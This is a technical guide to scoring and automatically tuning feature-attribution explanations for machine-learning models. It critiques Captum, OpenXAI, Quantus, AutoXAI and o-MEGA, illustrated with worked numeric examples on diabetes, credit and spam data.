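Nobody knows the correct attributions for most neural networks, so most scoring methods test an attribution indirectly. For example, they may change the features it ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes. In very simple models, people can read each feature's importance from the model itself, so OpenXAI uses such models to compare explanation methods against a known answer.

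### Captum's infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Captum has two scores that work with any PyTorch model and most of its attribution methods. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict the output's response to changes in the input:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top a(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, and $I$ is a random change that Captum subtracts from the input. The product $I^\top a(x)$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives a predicted fall in the output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual fall, so a lower score is better.

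This form suits the plain gradient, which is a rate of change. Integrated gradients already multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so multiplying by $I$ would count that distance twice. For methods like this, Kokhlikyan and colleagues replace $I$ with ones and zeros that mark which features moved to their baseline. On the earlier model $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(3,3)$. Setting both features to zero lowers the output by 6. The modified form correctly predicts 3 + 3 = 6, while the original form predicts 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 15.

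The score also depends on which changes the user tries. These are the squared errors for the same model when features go to zero:

| Attribution | Remove $x_1$ | Remove $x_2$ | Remove both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (3, 3) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient times input (6, 6) | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Integrated gradients has the better average, but gradient times input would do better, with a perfect 0, if the user removed only one feature at a time. The attribution $(4,4)$ has the lowest possible average, but no method in this example produces it, and its total of 8 doesn't match the output of 6.

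Captum's other score, maximum sensitivity, measures stability:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \frac{\|a(y)-a(x)\|}{\|a(x)\|}$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest relative change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$. For example, the plain gradient of $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ is $(3,2)$. Raising both inputs by 0.1 changes it to $(3.1, 2.1)$, a relative change of about 0.04. Captum estimates the maximum from random nearby inputs, so it can miss the largest change and report too low a value. A method that gave the same explanation for every input would get a perfect score of 0.

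Kokhlikyan and colleagues demonstrated both scores on six short film reviews, using integrated gradients and very small changes to the input. Infidelity was 0.00 for all six, and maximum sensitivity was between 0.02 and 0.05. The zeros are weak evidence of faithfulness. If a change moves the output by 0.05, even an all-zero attribution has a squared error of only 0.0025, which also rounds to 0.00. Alice should therefore also score a random or all-zero attribution for comparison.

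### OpenXAI's scores

OpenXAI has 11 basic scores. It also measures the gap between subgroups on each one, for a total of 22.

Six of the basic scores measure agreement with a known answer, which is the coefficients $w$ of a logistic regression, according to the appendix to OpenXAI's paper. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by its coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In the definitions below, $\text{top}_K$ means the $K$ features with the largest absolute values.

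- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two lists have in common, $|\text{top}_K(a) \cap \text{top}_K(w)| / K$.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1.
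- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that the two lists put in the same order. A random ranking gets about 0.5.

Two scores need no known answer. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top $K$ features and measures how far the output moves on average:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds noise to all the other features. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. OpenXAI scales every feature to the range 0 to 1, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It flips binary features with a probability of about 8%, which gives the same average change.

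The other three scores measure stability. Relative input stability (RIS) is

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\|a(x)-a(x')\| \,/\, \|a(x)\|}{\|x-x'\| \,/\, \|x\|}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Unlike Captum's score, it divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. In the product example both change by about 4%, so the ratio is 1. Relative output stability divides by the change in the predicted probabilities, and relative representation stability by the change in a hidden layer. OpenXAI reports all three as logarithms, so a ratio of 1 becomes 0 and lower numbers mean greater stability.

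For the subgroup gaps, OpenXAI averages a score separately over two groups, such as men and women, and compares the averages.

### Quantus

Quantus is a Python library that specialises in scoring explanations. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), it has more than 30 built-in metrics and accepts custom ones, but it includes no datasets. The users bring their own data, so Alice could apply it directly to her diabetes network. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, lists six groups of metrics in Quantus:

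| Group | What it measures | Similar scores in Captum or OpenXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the output responds to the features that the explanation ranks highly | Infidelity, PGI, PGU |
| Robustness | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Maximum sensitivity, RIS |
| Localization | Whether the attributions fall inside a region that a person has marked | – |
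| Complexity | How few features the explanation relies on | – |
| Randomization | Whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights | – |
| Axiomatic | Whether the attributions satisfy properties such as completeness | Captum's convergence delta |

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) introduced QGE, which compares the quality of an explanation with that of its inverse, and Quantus now includes it. Complexity metrics could help Alice because Bob wants a short explanation, and neither Captum's two scores nor OpenXAI's eleven measure length.

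### OpenXAI's data and models

OpenXAI's 16 trained models cover the synthetic dataset and seven real ones: German Credit, HELOC (applications for home equity loans), COMPAS (defendants released on bail), Adult Income, Give Me Some Credit, Pima-Indians Diabetes and Framingham Heart Study. Each neural network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the toolkit's six methods and its random control on the first 1,000 test records of each dataset. Some datasets have fewer test records than that. The Pima dataset, for example, has 768 records in total, so its standard 20% test set has about 154.

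OpenXAI creates the synthetic data in three steps:

1. It places ten clusters of records far apart in a space of 20 features, and makes the features within each cluster independent of one another.
2. It gives each cluster its own random weights between −1 and 1, and a mask that keeps each feature with a probability of 0.25. On average, five of the 20 features matter in each cluster.
3. It labels each record using only the features that its cluster's mask keeps, with the importance that the cluster's weights give them.

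The weights and mask are the known answer for the cluster. The features must be independent, because an accurate model could use either of two features that always moved together. Clusters must also be well separated so that no record falls between two of them and has two conflicting answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that, under these conditions, the most accurate possible model must follow the known answer, because if it ranked the features differently, someone could build a more accurate model that ranked them correctly.

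The argument has a gap, because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold each output falls. Two models can give every record the same label and still respond differently to small changes in a record far from the threshold. The theorem also covers only the most accurate possible model, while OpenXAI's logistic regression classifies 81.76% of the synthetic test records correctly and its neural network 90.32%. The logistic regression also uses one list of coefficients for all the data, so it couldn't match ten different answers.

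The published results don't seem to use the clusters' known answers. The plain gradient scores 1.000 on all six agreement measures for the synthetic logistic regression. It ranks the features the same way for every record, so it can perfectly match the model's own coefficients but not ten different lists. For the neural networks, the results include only prediction gaps and stability. The synthetic data could be used to test neural network explanations against known answers, but the results don't include such a test.

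### Results for logistic regression

HELOC has 9,871 applications with 23 features, and the task is to predict whether the applicant will repay. The scores below are for the logistic regression:

| Method | Pairwise rank agreement | Feature agreement | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
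| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SHAP | 0.603 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Gradient times input | 0.599 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

Taken at face value, the scores mean that three gradient methods are perfect and SHAP is only a little better than random numbers. The contrast is even greater on the Pima diabetes data, which are closest to Alice's problem. On pairwise rank agreement, the plain gradient scores 1.000, LIME 0.980 and SHAP 0.488.

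The random row also shows that feature agreement was probably averaged over fewer values of $K$ than the paper describes. A random ranking of 23 features shares $K/23$ of its top $K$ with the known answer on average, so averaging over every possible $K$, as the appendix describes, should give about 0.52. The reported 0.149 fits an average over only $K = 1$ to 6, roughly the top quarter of the features. The random scores on the other datasets fit the same pattern.

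### Why plain gradients win

The perfect scores follow from the choice of known answer. For a logistic regression with output $f$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(1-f)\,w_i$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is positive and the same for every feature, so the plain gradient's entries always have the same order and signs as the coefficients. SmoothGrad averages such gradients, so its entries do too.

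Integrated gradients gets a perfect score only because OpenXAI turns off the multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$, which leaves an average gradient. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and its pairwise rank agreement on HELOC would drop from 1.000 to 0.599.

LIME also benefits from its settings. OpenXAI configures it to draw altered copies very close to the original record and to keep the features continuous, so the fitted weights approximate the gradient. If LIME instead replaced whole features with a baseline, its results would be closer to SHAP's.

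A model with coefficients $(2,1)$ and no constant term illustrates the problem. For the input $(0.1, 3)$, the weighted sum is 3.2 and the predicted probability is 0.961.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient (the known answer) | 2 | 1 |
| Plain gradient of the weighted sum | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input for the weighted sum | 0.2 | 3 |
| Fall in probability if the feature goes to zero | 0.008 | 0.411 |
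| Average change in probability with noise of 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient scores 1 on pairwise rank agreement, and gradient times input scores 0. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero cuts the probability from 0.961 to 0.550, while setting $x_1$ to zero hardly changes it. OpenXAI scales its inputs, so a value of 3 would be out of range, but $(0.1, 0.9)$ produces the same reversal, with contributions of 0.2 and 0.9.

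Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. As in the earlier investment example, the coefficients are rates of change, while gradient times input measures contributions compared with zero. Contributions compared with a sensible baseline would probably be more useful to Bob, because the coefficients would give him the same ranking for every patient.

The prediction gaps don't provide independent support for the gradient methods. The last row of the table shows that small noise in $x_1$ changes the prediction twice as much as the same noise in $x_2$, because the coefficient of $x_1$ is twice as large. PGI therefore favours the plain gradient here, but it would favour gradient times input if OpenXAI set features to zero instead of adding noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found a similar problem with insertion and deletion, two popular scores for image explanations whose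 rankings depend heavily on the chosen baseline.

### Published criticism of the known answer

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that OpenXAI's coefficients reward gradients and LIME, and that they are the same explanation for every input. The paper promotes its own explanation method, but the algebra above supports its objection.

Their experiments also produced a different ranking when they explained a language model's predictions of court decisions and compared the attributions with passages that people had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5, their own method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. SHAP beat integrated gradients and LIME here, whereas both easily beat it on HELOC. However, the annotators marked what they thought mattered to the case, and the model may have relied on something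 else.

When an explanation of a neural network gets a low score, the fault could lie with the explanation method or with odd behaviour in the network. *XAI-Units* calls this the blame problem and avoids it by using models whose behaviour its developers know in advance. Logistic regression is simple enough to have the same advantage, so OpenXAI could keep it and add a second known answer, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, for methods that measure contributions.

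Other researchers have adopted the coefficients as a reference. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) used them to check a new way of evaluating attributions, so good results in that check partly reflect agreement with a measure that favours gradients. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) also used them for logistic regression, but it criticises the prediction gaps. In one of its tests, PGI and PGU had an overall error rate of 50%, while its proposed score, AXE, made no errors. It also found that the prediction gaps ranked random explanations particularly high, though in OpenXAI's own results random explanations usually come last.

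Another objection is that a feature can help a model without being related to the outcome. Suppose a laboratory machine gives higher blood readings when it is warm, and Alice's model subtracts a correction based on the machine's temperature. Temperature has nothing to do with diabetes, but removing it makes the predictions worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that methods that give such a feature high importance will look faithful. *EXACT* (2024) makes the same objection to the faithfulness and robustness scores in toolkits such as OpenXAI and Quantus. Alice is right to credit temperature, because her model uses it, but Bob would be wrong to conclude that temperature affects the disease.

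### Results for neural networks

Neural networks have no coefficients to compare with, so OpenXAI relies on the prediction gaps. These are the PGI scores on four datasets:

| Method | Pima | HELOC | Adult Income | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| LIME | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
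| SHAP | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.030 |

On Adult Income, SHAP did no better than random numbers on PGI, which measures how well an explanation finds the features whose small changes move the output. This is a limitation for someone who wants to know the effects of small changes. It doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about how much each feature contributes to the output, because PGI doesn't measure contributions.

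The order reverses on German Credit, where methods that measure contributions do better. This may be because many of its columns contain only zeros and ones, so any change is a full flip between the two. No method wins on all four datasets, so Alice can't assume that the best method on someone else's data will be the best on hers.

The sizes of the scores aren't comparable between datasets either, because a model whose output responds strongly to its inputs will have a larger gap even if the explanations are equally good. The plain gradient's 0.230 on Adult Income therefore doesn't mean that it explains that network three times as well as the Pima one.

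### Stability results

The table below gives the logarithm of RIS on the synthetic data, where lower is more stable:

| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.49 | 5.29 |
| Gradient times input | 2.50 | 5.21 |
| LIME | 9.10 | 21.11 |
| SHAP | 9.35 | 10.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.69 | 31.27 |
| Random | 11.58 | 11.58 |

Integrated gradients was the most stable method for the logistic regression, with a score of 1.17. The scores are logarithms, so the gap between LIME's 9.10 and random's 11.58 is larger than it looks. Assuming they are natural logarithms, which fits the size of the random score, LIME's explanations changed about one-twelfth as much as random numbers did.

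That is still a large change, given that OpenXAI moved each feature by only around 0.00001, which should make almost no difference to a logistic regression. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which all rely on random samples, score above 9, while the methods without sampling score below 3. Much of the instability in those three methods is therefore probably sampling noise. If so, Alice could reduce it by using more samples. Four times as many would roughly halve the noise and lower the score by about 0.7.

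SmoothGrad's 31.27 for the neural network is far worse than random, but it may come from a single record. Its standard error is 1.00 on the logarithmic scale, as it would be if one record accounted for nearly the whole average. RIS divides by the size of the explanation, so a record with attributions very close to zero can get an enormous score. A median would better reflect the typical record.

### Gaps between subgroups

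For logistic regression on the Adult Income dataset, gradient times input and SHAP had the most noticeable gaps in PGU between men and women. Agarwal and colleagues treat a large gap as evidence that a method's explanations are less reliable for one group.

But PGU can differ between groups even when every explanation is perfect. In a logistic regression, small noise changes the predicted probability $f$ in proportion to $f(1-f)$. Suppose, for illustration, that the model typically gives men a probability of 0.4 of earning over $50,000 and women a probability of 0.1. Then $f(1-f)$ is 0.24 for men and 0.09 for women, so the same noise moves men's predictions about 2.7 times as much. Before blaming the explanation method, Alice should compare the method's PGU gap between men and women with the gap for the model's coefficients, which are a perfect explanation by OpenXAI's standard.

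### Two sets of results and an old leaderboard

The scores above come from a later revision of OpenXAI's paper. The version published in 2022 has different numbers and some opposite conclusions:

| Result for logistic regression | 2022 version | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's pairwise rank agreement on HELOC | 0.982 | 0.923 |
| SHAP's pairwise rank agreement on HELOC | 0.645 | 0.603 |
| LIME's PGI on HELOC | 0.029, the lowest of all | 0.076, joint highest |
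| Random's PGI on HELOC | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Gradient times input's subgroup gap in PGU on Adult Income | among the smallest | among the largest |

The data also changed between the versions. For example, COMPAS went from 18,876 records to 6,172. Anyone who quotes an OpenXAI result should say which version it comes from.

OpenXAI also runs public leaderboards where researchers can submit their own methods. In January 2026, those on its website still showed agreement scores from 2022, including SHAP's 0.645 on HELOC, and each table had six rows, the same number as the toolkit's own methods. Some entries for Adult Income were still marked "TBD". In March 2026, SourcePulse's *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, a page that tracks the project's code, dated the last change to about a year earlier and listed no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. Nobody therefore seems to be updating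 the leaderboards regularly.

The old leaderboards also rank stability incorrectly, treating scores closest to zero as best. The scores are logarithms, and a negative score means that the explanation changed proportionally less than the input, so lower scores are more stable. On German Credit with logistic regression, SmoothGrad had the most stable explanations, with a score of −4.780, but the leaderboard ranked it last and put SHAP first with −0.230. The later revision of the paper correctly treats lower scores as better.

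The highest possible feature agreement score on the leaderboards is also below 1, and it depends on the number of features. Methods that match the coefficients perfectly get 0.957 on HELOC, which has 23 features, and 0.857 on COMPAS, which has seven. These are 22/23 and 6/7, probably because the software measured the area under a curve starting at one feature instead of zero. Alice would get a more useful comparison by running the current code on her own model and data, with a random control and a baseline that makes sense for Bob's patients.

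## How AutoXAI selects and tunes a method

Even with scores that suit her model, Alice would still have to decide which methods to compare and which settings to try. An automated explanation pipeline makes many of these decisions by trial and error. It can take over five steps:

1. Inspect the model to find out what layers and operations it contains.
2. Filter out methods that can't run on the model or don't answer the user's question.
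3. Run the remaining methods.
4. Score the explanations.
5. Tune the methods by changing their settings and repeating steps 3 and 4.

These steps correspond to PnPXAI's own components, which Kim and colleagues used as columns in their comparison of toolkits. The other four toolkits divide the work between user and software like this:

| Step | Captum | OmniXAI | OpenXAI | AutoXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
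| Inspect the model | user | user | user | not needed |
| Filter methods | user | user | user | software |
| Run methods | software | software | software | software |
| Score explanations | software, if the user asks for it | user | software | software |
| Tune settings | user | user | user | software |

AutoXAI can skip the inspection because all its methods need only the model's predictions. Alice can score an explanation with Captum or OpenXAI, but she has to think of better settings herself and rerun everything.

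### From a question to a shortlist

AutoXAI first asks the user two multiple-choice questions. One is what the explanation should answer, and the other is what form it should take. Alice picks "Why this prediction?" and a feature summary, which is an attribution. Each method and score in AutoXAI has tags for the questions and forms it suits, so her answers leave LIME and KernelSHAP, along with three scores:

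- infidelity, for faithfulness
- the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the input, for stability
- the number of features in the explanation, for brevity

Alice then gives each property a weight. The default is 1, a higher number makes the property more important, and 0 removes it.

AutoXAI's tags are fairly coarse. The tool treats LIME and KernelSHAP as competing ways to answer the same question, although LIME's weights can behave like rates of change, while KernelSHAP measures each feature's contribution to the prediction.

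### How the search works

AutoXAI tunes each method separately. It first scores the method with its default settings, then repeatedly proposes new settings, computes explanations, scores them and combines the scores into a single number. In the diabetes example, Alice allows 25 rounds.

AutoXAI chooses which settings to try using Bayesian optimisation, which is useful when each trial is slow and there is no gradient to follow. After every round, it fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts a score and an uncertainty for any untried settings. The optimiser then tries settings where the predicted score is high or the uncertainty is large.

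In the published rankings, LIME's tuned settings are the number of features to show and the number of altered copies. KernelSHAP has a third, a rule for selecting features. Neither list includes the baseline or LIME's kernel width, which can completely change an attribution.

The optimiser also tuned the number of altered copies KernelSHAP uses, but this setting probably had no effect on the published diabetes results. Those runs used between 1,148 and 1,571 copies, while ten features have only 1,024 combinations of present and absent, so KernelSHAP could have covered all of them in every run.

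### Combining the scores

For settings $h$, the combined score is

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q\big(m_q(h)\big)$$

where $c$ is the number of properties the user chose, $m_q(h)$ is the raw score for property $q$, and $w_q$ is its weight. The function $s_q$ puts the raw scores on a common scale using earlier results, so that a property measured in large numbers doesn't dominate. Higher is better for all the scaled scores.

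Alice and Bob chose weights of 1 for stability, 2 for faithfulness and 0.5 for brevity. Cugny and colleagues trained a small neural network on records of 442 diabetes patients and published these rows from AutoXAI's ranking:

| Method | Features shown | Stability | Faithfulness | Brevity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| LIME | 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
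| LIME | 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |
| KernelSHAP | 3 | −0.319 | −0.975 | 0.745 | −0.633 |
| KernelSHAP | 5 | 0.014 | −1.000 | 0.139 | −0.639 |

For the first row, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.727 + 2 \times 0.833 + 0.5 \times 1.351}{3} = 1.023$$

AutoXAI's top-ranked explanation therefore shows Bob one measurement out of ten. It is also the least faithful of the three LIME explanations, even though faithfulness had the largest weight.

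Setting the weight on brevity to zero reverses the order of the LIME rows. The combined scores become about 0.798 for one feature, 0.895 for three and 0.939 for five. A much smaller change is enough to alter the winner:

| Weight on brevity | Best of the published rows |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.48 | LIME with one feature |
| Between about 0.22 and 0.48 | LIME with three features |
| Below about 0.22 | LIME with five features |

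If Alice had picked a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5, AutoXAI would have ranked three measurements first, and she would have had little reason to prefer either weight. These figures come only from re-ranking the published rows. A new run with different weights would search different settings and might find a better result than any in those rows.

The scaling also makes the weights hard to interpret. The published brevity scores are consistent with a scale that subtracts the average of the results and divides by their spread. Dropping one feature raises the scaled brevity score by 0.303 on the diabetes data and by 0.407 on the Pima data, described below. A weight of 0.5 therefore favors short explanations about a third more on the Pima data, because the search tried a different range of lengths. Alice can't know this when she chooses the weights.

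A weighted sum also lets a very good score on one property make up for a bad score on another, and it can miss compromises. Suppose three explanations score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on faithfulness and brevity. With any weights that add up to 1, the third gets a total of 0.4 and one of the others gets at least 0.5, so the third can never rank first. Bob might still prefer it to an explanation that fails completely on one property. Alice could avoid part of this problem by rejecting explanations below a minimum faithfulness and ranking only the rest.

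Cugny and colleagues recommend that Bob look at explanations of several lengths and choose one with the scores in mind, rather than automatically accept the top row.

### Why KernelSHAP came last

KernelSHAP's low faithfulness on the diabetes data may come partly from how faithfulness is scored. AutoXAI uses the original form of infidelity with random noise, which suits explanations that measure rates of change but gives misleading scores to those that measure contributions, such as Shapley values. Integrated gradients had the same problem in the earlier product example.

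Cugny and colleagues suggest instead that the network makes little use of relationships between features, or uses them differently from how KernelSHAP detects them. That could also be true, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the mismatch between method and score. Alice could test this by dividing each KernelSHAP value by its feature's distance from its baseline, where that distance isn't close to zero, and scoring the resulting rates.

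The stability score has a similar problem, because it favors methods that produce smaller numbers. It divides the absolute change in the attributions by the change in the input, so halving every attribution would halve the measured instability without making the explanation any steadier. Short explanations may also score better because they contain fewer numbers that can change. In the published rows for both methods and both patient datasets, the one-feature explanation always scores as the most stable. Brevity may therefore have counted twice, through its own weight and through the stability score.

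### The Pima experiment

The second patient dataset, Pima Indians, has eight features, and the network predicts whether a patient has diabetes. With the same weights, the results were:

| Features shown | LIME faithfulness | LIME combined | KernelSHAP faithfulness | KernelSHAP combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.435 | 1.412 | 1.325 | 1.282 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.361 | −0.014 | 0.176 |
| 5 | −0.481 | −0.185 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

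KernelSHAP came much closer to LIME here and beat it at five features, so LIME's large lead on the first dataset doesn't generalise even to another small medical table.

The effect of length on LIME also reversed, with longer explanations more faithful on the first dataset but much less faithful on Pima. This is surprising because a longer explanation contains more information about the model. One possible reason is that the noise barely changes the classifier's output for many patients. As with Captum's film reviews, an all-zero attribution would then score almost perfectly, and every extra number would add error. If so, the top explanation on Pima ranked first partly because it was short.

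### Choosing example messages

Cugny and colleagues also describe Charli, who manages a laboratory's chat service and trains a neural network to block spam. The network blocks some genuine messages, and Charli wants to see what its mistakes look like. Charli therefore asks what kind of data leads to a given prediction and chooses data points as the form of explanation. AutoXAI then compares three methods that select prototypes:

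- k-medoids divides the messages into groups and picks the most central message in each.
- MMD-critic picks prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all the messages.
- Protodash generalises MMD-critic and also gives each prototype a weight for its importance.

AutoXAI scores a set of prototypes on coverage, diversity and size. For coverage, Cugny and colleagues introduced a measure called non-representativeness:

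$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, d(x_i, e_j)$$

This is the average distance from each message $x_i$ to its nearest prototype $e_j$, so lower is better. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of prototypes, and a high value means little repetition.

If three messages are at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, choosing 0 and 1 as prototypes gives a non-representativeness of 3 and a diversity of 1. Choosing 0 and 10 improves both scores, to 0.33 and 10. Choosing all three reduces non-representativeness to 0, but the set is larger and its diversity falls to 6.7.

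Charli gave coverage and size weights of 2 and diversity a weight of 1. The best four of the published results were:

| Method | Prototypes | Coverage | Diversity | Size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | 16 | 0.904 | 0.248 | −0.303 | 0.483 |
| MMD-critic | 13 | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.030 | 0.466 |
| Protodash | 11 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| MMD-critic | 5 | −0.660 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.367 |

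Raising the weight on size from 2 to 2.5 would move MMD-critic with five prototypes from fourth place to first. A small change in the weights can therefore change the choice of method as well as the length of the explanation.

The prototypes of wrongly blocked messages included "Unlimited texts. Limited minutes." and an offer of hotel nights. The prototypes of missed spam included "FROM 88066 LOST £12 HELP". Charli can show such examples to colleagues and collect more training data like them, but the examples don't show which words influenced the network's predictions.

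This explanation also makes little use of the network. Charli uses it to sort the messages into four groups: blocked spam, missed spam, genuine messages that got through and genuine messages that were blocked. AutoXAI then measures the similarity between messages using 8,714 word weights for each one. Two messages with similar representations in the network could share no words and so be far apart by this measure.

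### Saving computing time

Stability is slow to score because AutoXAI searches around each patient for the nearby record whose explanation differs most, and every record it tries needs a new explanation. AutoXAI has three ways to save time, all adapted from software that tunes machine-learning models:

- Sampling computes explanations for only some of the records.
- Early stopping ends the scoring once the running result has almost stopped changing. It can also end the whole search when the best score hasn't improved for several rounds.
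- Information sharing reuses earlier work. For stability, AutoXAI keeps the worst nearby records it found with previous settings. For infidelity, it keeps the altered inputs and the model's predictions for them.

Cugny and colleagues timed early stopping and information sharing on a laptop, using LIME with default settings on the first diabetes dataset. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Strategy | Stability: time | Stability: score | Infidelity: time | Infidelity: score |
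|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 488.04 s | −70.67 ± 0.64 | 11.84 s | −5.29 ± 0.06 |
| Early stopping | 17.45 s | −67.41 ± 3.26 | 0.46 s | −5.00 ± 0.78 |
| Information sharing | 34.15 s | −69.22 ± 2.24 | 9.32 s | −5.40 ± 0.12 |
| Both | 1.22 s | −67.62 ± 3.12 | 0.35 s | −5.48 ± 0.60 |

Together, the two strategies made stability scoring 400 times as fast. If every round took as long as this one, 25 rounds of scoring both properties would take about 40 seconds instead of three and a half hours, which makes AutoXAI practical on an ordinary laptop.

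The average scores changed by only about 4%. The small improvement in stability probably isn't real, because a shorter search can miss some of the worst records. The increase in random variation is more serious, since the standard deviation became about five times as large for stability and ten times as large for infidelity. Cugny and colleagues used both strategies in the diabetes experiment, where the top two explanations differ by only 0.004, so running it again could easily reverse their order.

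### What the experiments leave open

Cugny and colleagues tested AutoXAI with only two attribution methods, on two small tabular datasets and one type of network. The published results don't include default or randomly chosen settings, so they show which of AutoXAI's candidates scored best but not how much Alice gains from 25 rounds of tuning.

AutoXAI chooses one set of settings for the whole dataset, based on scores across many patients. Bob wants explanations for rare cases, and settings that work well for typical patients may work badly for those cases. Sampling and early stopping make this worse because they may leave rare patients out of the scoring. Alice could score the explanations on a separate set of unusual patients before trusting the recommendation.

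Nobody tested whether real people in Bob's or Charli's position would make better decisions with AutoXAI's recommendations. Cugny and colleagues list feedback from real users as future work. They also warn that favouring one property too strongly can introduce bias. A small set of prototypes may leave out rare kinds of message, and a short attribution may omit a feature that the model shouldn't use. The diabetes records include the patient's sex, for example, and a one-feature explanation could easily leave out its effect. *Clash of the Explainers* (2023) repeats the concern about bias from the user's preferences and describes AutoXAI as a tool mainly for data scientists.

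The public code reproduces these two examples and depends on separate packages for SHAP, k-medoids and Bayesian optimisation. It is best treated as research code that will take some work to adapt. Alice may also want to check that she has the right project, because other software has the same name. KInIT's *Explainable AI* uses "AutoXAI" for work at a Slovak research institute, and OwnYourAI's *Unlocking AI Explainability with AutoXAI* describes a system that recommends methods based on their past results on similar datasets.

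### o-MEGA: the same idea for text

*o-MEGA*, a later tool inspired by AutoXAI, is designed for language models that judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) apply it to fact-checking, where a model matches a social media post with a claim that fact-checkers have already examined. *o-MEGA* uses the Optuna library to search the settings of 11 attribution methods, nine of them from Captum.

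It scores explanations on faithfulness and on plausibility, which is how well they agree with words that people marked as important. Five annotators provided the marks for 512 pairs of posts and claims. With equal weights, some of the results were:

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Plain gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
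| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.952 | 0.563 | 0.757 |
| A version of LRP for transformers | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

Across all 11 methods, faithfulness varies by 0.04 and plausibility by 0.32, so plausibility largely determines the ranking despite the equal weights. AutoXAI's scaling is meant to prevent this. Occlusion would still come first if both scores were scaled by their spread. But it wins because its explanations agree best with the annotators, and a model can rely on words that no annotator would mark.

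o-MEGA's searches chose different methods depending on how it treated the two scores. When it combined them into one, even an exhaustive search of 35 settings chose the plain gradient, with a score of 0.784. When it kept them separate, an exhaustive search chose occlusion, whose two scores average about 0.80. If both searches covered the same settings and data, and the combined score weighted the two equally, the first search should have found that result too. Kriš and colleagues don't explain the difference, so users should look at the whole ranking before relying on the top method.

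Selective search saved a useful but modest amount of time. Optuna's default type of optimiser matched the exhaustive search's single-score result in 14 trials and 23 minutes, while the exhaustive search took 67 minutes. A Gaussian process, the approach AutoXAI uses, took 40 minutes and scored slightly lower. There are only 35 combinations, so a user who explains the same model many times could try them all.

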